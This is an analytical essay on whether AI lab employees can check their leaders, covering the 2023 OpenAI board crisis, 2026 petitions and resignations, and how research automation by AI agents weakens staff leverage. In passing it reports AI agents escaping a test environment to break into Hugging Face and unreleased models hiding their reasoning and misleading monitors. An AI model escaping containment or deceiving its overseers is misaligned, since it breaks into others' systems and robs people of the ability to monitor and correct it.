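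The timing makes this motive plausible but does not show how many people signed because of it. Sutskever said under oath that he had not been worried about losing his shares. Microsoft's estimate of $25 billion suggests that it expected to compensate the people it hired for at least some of what they would give up, which would have made leaving less costly. A signature also does not show whether someone wanted to save their shares or the company. A better test would be whether recent hires with few shares signed as readily as colleagues who had been there for years. The overall signing rate of 97% suggests that at least some recent hires signed, since OpenAI had doubled its staff that year.

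These motives all favoured the same outcome, which helps explain why almost everyone signed. Someone who admired Altman could sign the same letter as someone who distrusted him but feared Microsoft more. When employees object to a dangerous release, their motives are unlikely to align in this way, because concern for their shares and the company's survival may give them reasons to keep quiet.

### Which check the staff removed

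Employees who can obstruct their leaders are one possible check on an AI lab, and a board that can dismiss its chief executive is another. At OpenAI, the employees used their power to defeat the board. Observers disagree about whether this was an abuse of that power.

One view is that the staff checked a board that answered to nobody, since a nonprofit has no owners who can vote its directors out. Four directors had dismissed the head of one of the world's most important AI companies without hearing his side, consulting its investors or explaining themselves. They then considered handing the company to a competitor, and at least one of them was willing to see it destroyed. The employees were probably best placed to make the board reconsider, because it depended on their work.

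On the other view, the staff disabled a safety check while it was doing its job. The nonprofit's directors were there to keep commercial pressure from overriding the mission, and they could not do this if the chief executive misled them. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and that it should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from one. Murati's testimony about the safety review suggests that the directors' worry was more than a clash of personalities. Altman denies trying to deceive them and has attributed some of the dispute to "misunderstandings" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

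Later events give some support to the second view. Campbell told the jury that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very powerful AI, soon after Sutskever left in May 2024, and dissolved Campbell's team later that year. Nadella and Altman had exchanged messages about who should join the new board, so the largest investor had a say in choosing directors who were supposed to resist investors. It is less clear that the old board would have saved the safety teams. Both teams lasted months after that board was replaced, and directors do not usually decide which research groups a company keeps.

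The letter's demands suggest that employees wanted more than to hold the board to account. They could have asked for an independent inquiry, with Altman suspended until it reported. Instead they insisted on his return and the directors' resignation before anyone outside the board had examined the evidence. The inquiry took place with Altman already back in charge. In March 2024 the investigators concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he regained his seat on the board. OpenAI did not publish a written report, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the case against him was.

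The directors had handled the dismissal badly enough to deserve a challenge. But the staff went further and forced out most of the people who had tried to hold Altman to account, which in practice weakened oversight of him. OpenAI's later directors kept the legal power to dismiss him, but they knew that most of the directors who last used it had lost their seats.

The episode is poor evidence that employees could have stopped Altman from doing something dangerous. OpenAI's senior executives signed the letter, its investors wanted the same result, and its largest investor, Microsoft, offered everyone a job. A staff revolt against Altman would probably have had none of this help. Microsoft would have had little reason to spend $25 billion on hiring people who wanted to delay a product it planned to sell, and executives who owed their positions to Altman would have been slower to sign.

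Staff leverage can protect a leader from oversight as well as restrain him, depending on what the staff want. This matters more in a small lab, where the chief executive may have chosen every employee personally. Fifty irreplaceable employees could stop a reckless leader, but they could also stop a board from removing him if he had hired them for their loyalty.

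## Petitions, public dissent and resignations: pressure short of a strike

Most protest at the labs since the OpenAI letter of November 2023 has involved no threat of mass departure. Employees sign petitions, criticise their company on social media or resign one at a time, and the company's work continues. When someone resigns alone, what they say when they leave often matters more than the loss of their labour.

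Public dissent can hurt a lab's leader even when staff keep working. A lab that presents itself as careful may lose customers' trust when its own researchers call it reckless, and legislators have reason to listen to people who have worked with the models. Dissent can also make hiring harder. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that the most sought-after researchers received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. A leader also has to consider that employees who complain may later leave.

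Automation would make hiring and departures matter less to a lab. But employees could still damage its reputation or give evidence to a legislature, as long as they knew what was happening inside the company.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that the labs might be close to automating AI research and that people might then lose the ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

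The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

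On the first day, the list had 533 signatures from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The total reached 1,224 by the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, when the software developer Simon Willison mentioned it on his blog.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed the letter on the first day. The estimate uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, which listed 10,473 employees at OpenAI, far more than the 8,000 it reportedly planned to have by the end of the year. The true share at OpenAI was therefore probably between 4% and 8%. That is still far below the 97% who signed in 2023, although the new list included many senior people.

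The petition's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed the petition by the next day, when Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

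A petition checks leaders if it makes it harder for them to do something they want to do. This one put little pressure on Amodei, because Anthropic had itself called for a coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June. It was also addressed to Washington and required nothing of the labs. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories answer that a lab that stops alone gives the lead to a competitor. That may be true, but it also gives each chief executive an excuse not to act first.

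Management's support probably limited what the petition could demand. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the text played down the danger. Mowshowitz replied that its ambiguity was deliberate and attracted more signatures. Many of the executives would presumably not have supported a demand that the labs stop training until they met some safety standard. OpenAI's changes to the draft are not public, but a company that helps to write its employees' petition can keep out the requests it would find hardest to refuse.

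On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Signing the text, which Amodei could do comfortably, put Meta's chief scientist in open disagreement with Zuckerberg.

Even at Anthropic and OpenAI, employees could hold their leaders to the petition. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had set a precedent in 2023 by signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Time reported. Critics still quote it against them. But all three companies went on to build much more powerful models, so signing has not constrained leaders much so far.

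### Coxon, Robinson and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon of Anthropic also signed "Pacing the Frontier". He researched pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned and was leaving the industry, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly".

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his argument that the labs' safety work is real but inadequate given the pressure they are under. In his view, researchers see the hazards and carry on because they think a competitor would otherwise move faster. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reports that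 he suggested other researchers take "this moment to call for different conditions".

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that the race would force it to cut corners (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He had worked there for only four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. His departure can hardly have slowed Anthropic's research, but his posts had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog.

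Several colleagues supported him in public and kept their jobs. The most senior was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

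Amodei then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and published an essay calling for the whole industry to pace its development. Anthropic had held a similar position since June, so Coxon's resignation does not fully account for the essay. The day before Coxon resigned, Pachocki had also said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Coxon may have affected when Amodei wrote the essay and how many people paid attention to it.

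Webb Wright (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "HOAX" and that both labs continued to train more powerful models. Employees can embarrass a leader who denies a danger more easily than one who agrees with them and carries on, unless they ask for something specific that he can be seen to refuse.

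David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made more practical criticisms when he quit. In an *Atlantic* essay at the start of October, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works for more capable systems. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where slow planning and several layers of backup keep one mistake from becoming a disaster. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. When the essay appeared, OpenAI had already shelved the launch of a model that week after the model failed safety tests.

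### Whether worried employees should leave

Coxon and Hubinger hold similar beliefs about the danger but made opposite choices. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, sides with Coxon. On 8 October he published an open letter to lab researchers, Bengio (2026), *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

The argument for leaving starts from the claim that the labs' work puts everyone at serious risk. Hubinger accepts this claim, so he must disagree with Coxon about something else, possibly whether a given employee adds to the risk. Coxon plainly did, because his work made models more capable. A safety researcher can answer that the company would release its models anyway, and that they would be more dangerous without safety work. Bengio responds that the labs' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the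 goal of getting the next model out. Safety researchers who find problems that the company then fixes may speed up a release, but a lab that never found those problems might release the model even sooner.

For a resignation to put pressure on a lab, leaving must also make a difference. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped. If they leave, they expect less conscientious people to replace them, and if they stay, they may take part in enormous harm. That expectation is reasonable for most staff, but less so for the scarce researchers whom labs pay extraordinary sums.

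People may achieve more by staying inside a lab than by resigning. Bengio concedes that lab employees have far more information and resources than the public. Hubinger's warning was striking partly because he still ran the research he was describing. Departures also leave fewer critics inside. But Coxon told *Time*, in a passage Bengio quotes, that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and thought the best they could do was "put their head down". Someone who stays in order to have influence, but would never refuse a task or speak out, is not using that influence.

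People who leave need somewhere useful to go. Bengio offers LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, so he is recruiting as well as giving moral advice. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Joe Benton left Anthropic to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the dangers of AI systems. Benton thinks governments will not find the political resolve to restrain AI while outsiders cannot see the most advanced work. This lack of visibility is a good reason to build outside checks, but it is also a reason to stay, because an evaluator without access to a lab's models knows less than the lab's own testers.

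The case for leaving is strongest for people like Coxon, who improve the models' capabilities and are expensive to replace. It is weaker for safety staff who see the test results first and are prepared to act on them. Timing matters for both groups. If 50 worried researchers leave separately over a year, their lab can replace them one by one, and none of them will be there to join a later protest. If they leave in the same week, the lab may have to stop some of its work.

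### What the dissent changed

By October, some people thought the researchers' criticism was changing company policy. Curi described a small group of elite researchers with extraordinary influence at OpenAI and other labs, citing three cases. A source close to the Trump administration complained to her that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

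The best-supported case concerns Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. According to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026), he and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. Some OpenAI researchers openly criticised the fund. At the end of September, news broke that Brockman had told staff he did not plan to give the second $25 million, which he called "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the episode using internal Slack messages.

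Brockman was also under pressure from outside. The organisers of a ChatGPT boycott had assembled more than 50 groups to make the fund a liability for politicians, according to their own website, Bleeding the Future's *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections*. Staff pressure probably contributed too, because a donor worried only about the public would have had less reason to explain himself to employees, and "distraction" sounds like a complaint about arguments at work.

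However, the concession required little sacrifice. The money was Brockman's own, so OpenAI gave up no product or contract. The fund also did not urgently need it. It still reported $34 million in cash late in October, less than two weeks before the midterm elections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

OpenAI's support for state laws would be a more important achievement. The company backed an Illinois bill requiring transparency from AI developers and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with legislators. They may be right, but they were describing their own influence. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the pace of its technology's progress "ultimately drives" its positions.

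Sources close to the companies gave Curi a less flattering explanation, that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it in their favour. The Hugging Face break-in had strengthened the legislators' position. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on 3 September, cited AI agents that had hacked real companies as a warning. According to a source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the break-in had also begun a broader change of thinking inside the labs.

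In February, insiders raised alarms about the new models, but the subject got almost no attention in the White House or Congress, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). By September, after the break-in, legislators were quoting researchers' fears and proposing bills. This change suggests that the incidents mattered a great deal. Staff dissent seems to have more influence when an event has just made it credible, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's employees would have achieved without the break-in.

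Curi's claim about Anthropic is the weakest of the three. She writes that researchers complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the two clashed in early 2026, but she does not say what the researchers did or which terms changed. Amodei had refused the Pentagon's terms himself, though his employees may have made it harder for him to compromise later. When a leader and his staff want the same thing, an outsider cannot tell which of them prevented a deal.

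All three cases involve politics or outside relations, and none shows employees stopping a training run or a release through argument alone. OpenAI also showed that its tolerance had limits when it dismissed three employees on 1 October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

### Models too dangerous to release

By late November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to the people monitoring them.

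Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would put profit first. The sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff. Unlike a petition, the report gives a chief executive no count of how many employees might refuse to work on a release.

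OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither company promised to stop training or gave its employees a say in when to stop.

Some staff suggested keeping the strongest models for use inside the labs. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the summer's break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. Internal use would also give employees one less opportunity to object. Testers and engineers can refuse to prepare a launch, but without one they would have to refuse the research itself, and the models they are worried about can already do part of it.

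## How far AI agents can replace AI researchers

A lab's leader can more easily ignore a refusal if AI agents can do the refused work without the people refusing, and before the delay becomes too damaging. An employee's substitutability is how well and how quickly something else, here AI agents, can do their work. For example, an agent might be able to find the fault in a failed training run only if a researcher tells it where to look and checks the answer. If that researcher is one of those refusing, the leader needs a willing colleague who knows enough to take over. Agents that could do the job in six months would not save a launch planned for next week.

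### When a small payroll helps staff

Economists have long studied a similar problem, which is how many jobs workers lose when they win higher pay. Alfred Marshall described the main influences in 1890, and John Hicks put them into a formula in 1932:

elasticity of labour demand = (1 − s)σ + sη

The result is the percentage by which employment falls when wages rise by 1%, so a smaller result means workers are in a stronger position. Labour's share of the employer's total costs is s. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily other inputs can replace labour. The elasticity of demand, η (eta), is the percentage by which sales fall when the product's price rises by 1%.

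When wages rise by 1%, average costs rise by s%. Labour becomes (1 − s)% more expensive relative to that average, so the employer uses σ(1 − s)% less of it per unit of output. The employer also passes the s% increase on to customers, who buy ηs% less, so the company needs fewer workers.

Suppose that η is 1.5 and that automation reduces payroll from 40% of a lab's costs to 10%. The 40% starting point is roughly realistic, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

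| Ease of substitution | Payroll 40% of costs | Payroll 10% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 (agents are poor substitutes) | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| σ = 3 (agents are good substitutes) | 2.4 | 2.85 |

If agents are poor substitutes for researchers, a 10% pay rise eliminates about 8% of research jobs at first, but only about 4% once payroll is a small share of the lab's costs, because wages then hardly affect its prices. If agents are good substitutes, the loss grows from about 24% to more than 28% as payroll's share falls. Hicks showed that a small share of costs helps workers only if σ (how easily agents can replace researchers) is below η (how strongly demand responds to the lab's prices), whereas Marshall had thought it always helped them.

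The example keeps σ fixed while payroll shrinks, but agents that took over most of the work would probably raise σ too. A lab could then move from the top left of the table to the bottom right, from 0.78 to 2.85. Its remaining staff would be much weaker, even though they cost the company little.

A rule about wages is an imperfect guide to disputes over policy. Staff who object to a release withdraw their labour altogether rather than making it slightly more expensive. The decision they want could cost the lab far more than a pay rise, and it has little to do with how customers respond to higher prices. The rule treats all employees alike, although a few dozen of them may control a necessary stage, and it describes adjustments that can take years.

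The ease of substitution, measured by σ, still matters in a policy dispute. In the model economists usually use to estimate σ, output without labour falls to zero if σ is below 1, but some output continues if σ is above 1.

### Estimates from the labs' past spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for research at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek. They gathered 27 yearly observations of headcounts, wages and computing costs from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If labs respond to a 1% fall in the price of computing relative to wages by raising computing power per employee by more than 1%, computing power and labor are good substitutes.

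Whitfill and Wu's basic calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labs can easily replace research labour with computing power. But realistic experiments need more computing power as models grow, so they made a second calculation using the number of nearly full-sized experiments a lab could run instead of its raw computing power. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

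The data are too weak to choose between these answers. The headcounts did not separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu also assumed, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024, that every lab always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did no research labour before 2025, so their estimate of σ measures whether computing power can make up for a shortage of thinking, whoever does the thinking. Even with a reliable estimate, a leader would not know whether agents can replace the staff. If σ is close to zero, a lab that loses its researchers cannot make up for the loss by using more chips for experiments. It might still manage if agents could do the thinking, but computing power would then become the scarce input.

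Later papers have not filled this gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides AI research into interdependent tasks, so the tasks only people can do hold back the rest. Staff leverage depends on the share of such tasks. The paper assumes that this share shrinks as the technology improves, but does not measure it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence on whether computing power would limit automated research and finds it mixed.

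Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, though they acknowledge that this would be expensive. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### What the labs have measured

Since September 2026 the labs have published figures on how much of their research is done by AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covered the months up to August, and OpenAI published a sequel with the same main title on 18 November. The October figures below come from the sequel, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

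| OpenAI's measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median agent use per researcher per day, at list prices | over $600 (August) | $2,400 |
| Agent workdays of eight hours per researcher per day | 3.1 (August) | 5.7 |
| Unassisted success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Unassisted success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

At $2,400 a day, agents would cost $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays less than its list prices, but payroll's share of research costs is probably falling, as in the worked example. The 5.7 workdays measure only how long agents ran, including any time spent on useless work.

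The success rates are more informative. For the September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so a 46% success rate does not mean that agents can do 46% of the research. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate.

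AI agents' success varies greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. An engineer who maintains that code would therefore be harder to replace than one who monitors training runs for faults.

Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, from research, and a large gain in engineering may do little for research.

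Readers of an analysis by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa discussed this difficulty. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects. If the amount of code grows far more than that, some of it must be code that nobody would previously have thought worth writing, unless agents have also taken over some of the other work.

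Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a measure closer to research. It counts Claude as leading a task if Claude completes most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. By that measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic weighted tasks by how long they would take a person and relied partly on Claude's own ratings, according to The Rundown AI. Claude may overrate its own contribution, but that bias could explain the whole increase only if it had grown a great deal since February.

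### Tasks that still need people

In September OpenAI wrote that people still choose what it works on, which findings to follow up, and whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" its systems. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. For the November post, OpenAI interviewed staff, who criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". The staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for training the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

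Evidence on how well models exercise that judgment is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Si and colleagues (2025), who found that AI-generated ideas for AI research earned high ratings compared with people's ideas. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found a range of weaknesses in AI systems' research taste and ability to carry out ideas.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and these results are also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues' summary says that models generally did better than people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, where the aim is to improve a measurable result, but that the models solved few complex debugging problems.

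On theoretical grounds, the same economists expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making inference more efficient, and less where they are hard to check, as in designing a model's architecture. If so, a leader would find it harder to work around a refusal by staff who design architectures than by staff who work on inference. But the 75% failure rate on complex inference code suggests that easy checking is not always enough. Test questions also differ from the problems of training a real model, so a good score does not prove agents could replace a lab's researchers.

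People are also still needed to approve what agents do. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer could refuse, but approving a tested repair takes much less time and knowledge than making one, so a manager could easily find somebody else to approve it. People still decide whether to scale or release a model, but they are mostly the leaders whom the staff would be trying to stop.

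### Working without the people who refuse

OpenAI counts a task as unassisted if nobody stepped in while the agent worked, but a researcher still had to choose the task. Longer tasks often needed more help. In the six months before the September post, someone intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If every researcher stopped work, agents could finish the tasks they had started and check existing training runs, but few people would be left to tell them what to do next.

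Agents can weaken a partial refusal without replacing the whole staff if they let the researchers who keep working cover for those who stop. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers reached daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, so one willing researcher can direct work that several people used to do. If 50 of 100 researchers had refused a project before agents existed, its leader would have lost about half the labour. With agents, the other 50 might make up most of that loss, provided they know how to do the refused work.

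Some of OpenAI's researchers think they could manage with far fewer colleagues. In a survey of 101 people for the November post, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, and respondents probably did not imagine losing the colleagues they could least spare, as they might in a refusal.

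Agents also reduce the leverage of staff who help their colleagues. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. The staff who ran these sessions could once have slowed many experiments by refusing to help with a model they thought unsafe, but their colleagues can now ask an agent instead.

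No lab has published an estimate of how much losing researchers would slow it down, but estimates of how much faster work speeds up progress allow a rough guess. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fivefold gain would be enough. If the same relationships held in reverse, losing half of the research labour would slow progress by about 12% on Anthropic's figure and 26% on Redwood's. The loss could be much larger if the people who stopped work controlled a necessary stage of the research.

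The effect of a refusal also depends on whether it covers one model or all of them. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. If staff refused to work on a single model, the lab might similarly move its chips and agents to another. The refusal would then succeed if staff objected only to that model, but not if they wanted the lab to slow down.

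Researchers could make themselves harder to replace by keeping some of their knowledge off the company's systems. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises an experiment by Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li with 971 people recruited online. Half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of people's work, including the participants' own survey answers. Of these, 41% refused a $10 bonus for sharing their past answers, compared with 25% of those who watched a video that did not mention AI training.

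Lab researchers know better than most people what a model can learn from records of how people work, so they have more reason to withhold what they know. But they have less opportunity to do so, because they use coding agents throughout the day and their instructions leave such a record. A researcher who avoided the agents to protect that knowledge would fall behind colleagues who used them.

### How soon agents could take over

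OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. These include tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours fits the announcement better if humans direct the system often. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

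The best outside evidence on speed comes from METR, which had staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate was 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

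Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR agreed in a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

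Labs may still need people even if AI progress speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power only if each one-point rise in a standard index of model capabilities made research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that the gain had been around 9% since coding agents appeared, though it had recently been increasing. If they are right, a lab that stopped adding both people and chips in September would have seen its progress slow. They stress that both their data and their model are very uncertain.

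Researchers' judgment may not protect them from automation for long. One OpenAI researcher interviewed by the company said they had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some leading researchers see less and less time in which their expertise will command a premium, and worry that they will lose bargaining power as AI automates more of their work.

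People outside the labs cannot tell how long that period will last. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Employees who can see such evidence can judge better than outsiders. But a researcher deciding whether to refuse may know only how well agents do that researcher's own job, while a leader can usually see the results from every team.

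## Whether a smaller staff is stronger or weaker

Two arguments about a lab with a small staff reach opposite conclusions, one based on how few people remain and the other on the AI agents that replaced the rest.

The scarcity argument has four premises:

1. When a lab has fewer employees, fewer colleagues can take over any one person's work.
2. The work that people still do is work the lab cannot do without.
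3. A refusal therefore costs the leader more than it would in a larger lab.
4. Leaders concede more when a refusal costs them more.

It concludes that each employee of a smaller lab can block more. The replacement argument also has four:

1. A lab becomes small because AI agents have taken over what employees used to do.
2. The same agents could do most of the remaining work if the employees stopped.
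3. A refusal therefore costs the leader less, even if everyone joins it.
4. Leaders concede less when a refusal costs them less.

It concludes that the staff of a smaller lab can block less, separately or together.

The two arguments differ over how much the lab could produce if its last employees stopped work, not over how leaders respond to losses. Headcount alone is not enough to tell how much that would be. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, gives the example of farming in a 2026 post on her blog Planned Obsolescence. Ploughs and combine harvesters have made farm workers far more productive, but they still need operators, so a country without farm workers would have no harvest. A lab could likewise shed 99% of its staff and still depend completely on the other 1%. But if its agents could choose and run experiments unaided, that 1% would have almost no leverage over the leader.

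### The leader's fallback

In bargaining theory, each side's fallback is what it would get without an agreement, and the surplus is what the two sides can produce together beyond their combined fallbacks. Suppose a lab with one employee produces an output of 1, and its leader could produce r with AI agents alone. For simplicity, assume the employee would get nothing by leaving, though this is unrealistic for a sought-after researcher. The surplus is then 1 − r. If the two sides split it evenly, the employee gets half of it, and the leader gets r plus the other half.

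The Shapley value extends this idea to larger groups. Suppose people join a project one at a time, and each arrival adds some output. A person's Shapley value is the output their arrival adds, averaged over every possible order of joining.

Now suppose that the lab needs its leader, who controls the chips, and all n employees to produce the full output of 1. If any employee is missing, the leader and the agents produce r. Employees without the leader produce nothing. An employee then adds something only by arriving last, when output rises from r to 1. Each of the n + 1 people is equally likely to arrive last, so:

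each employee's share = (1 − r)/(n + 1)

The leader gets the rest.

| Employees (n) | Output with agents alone (r) | Each employee | All employees | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.8 | 2% | 18% | 82% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 10% | 10% | 90% |

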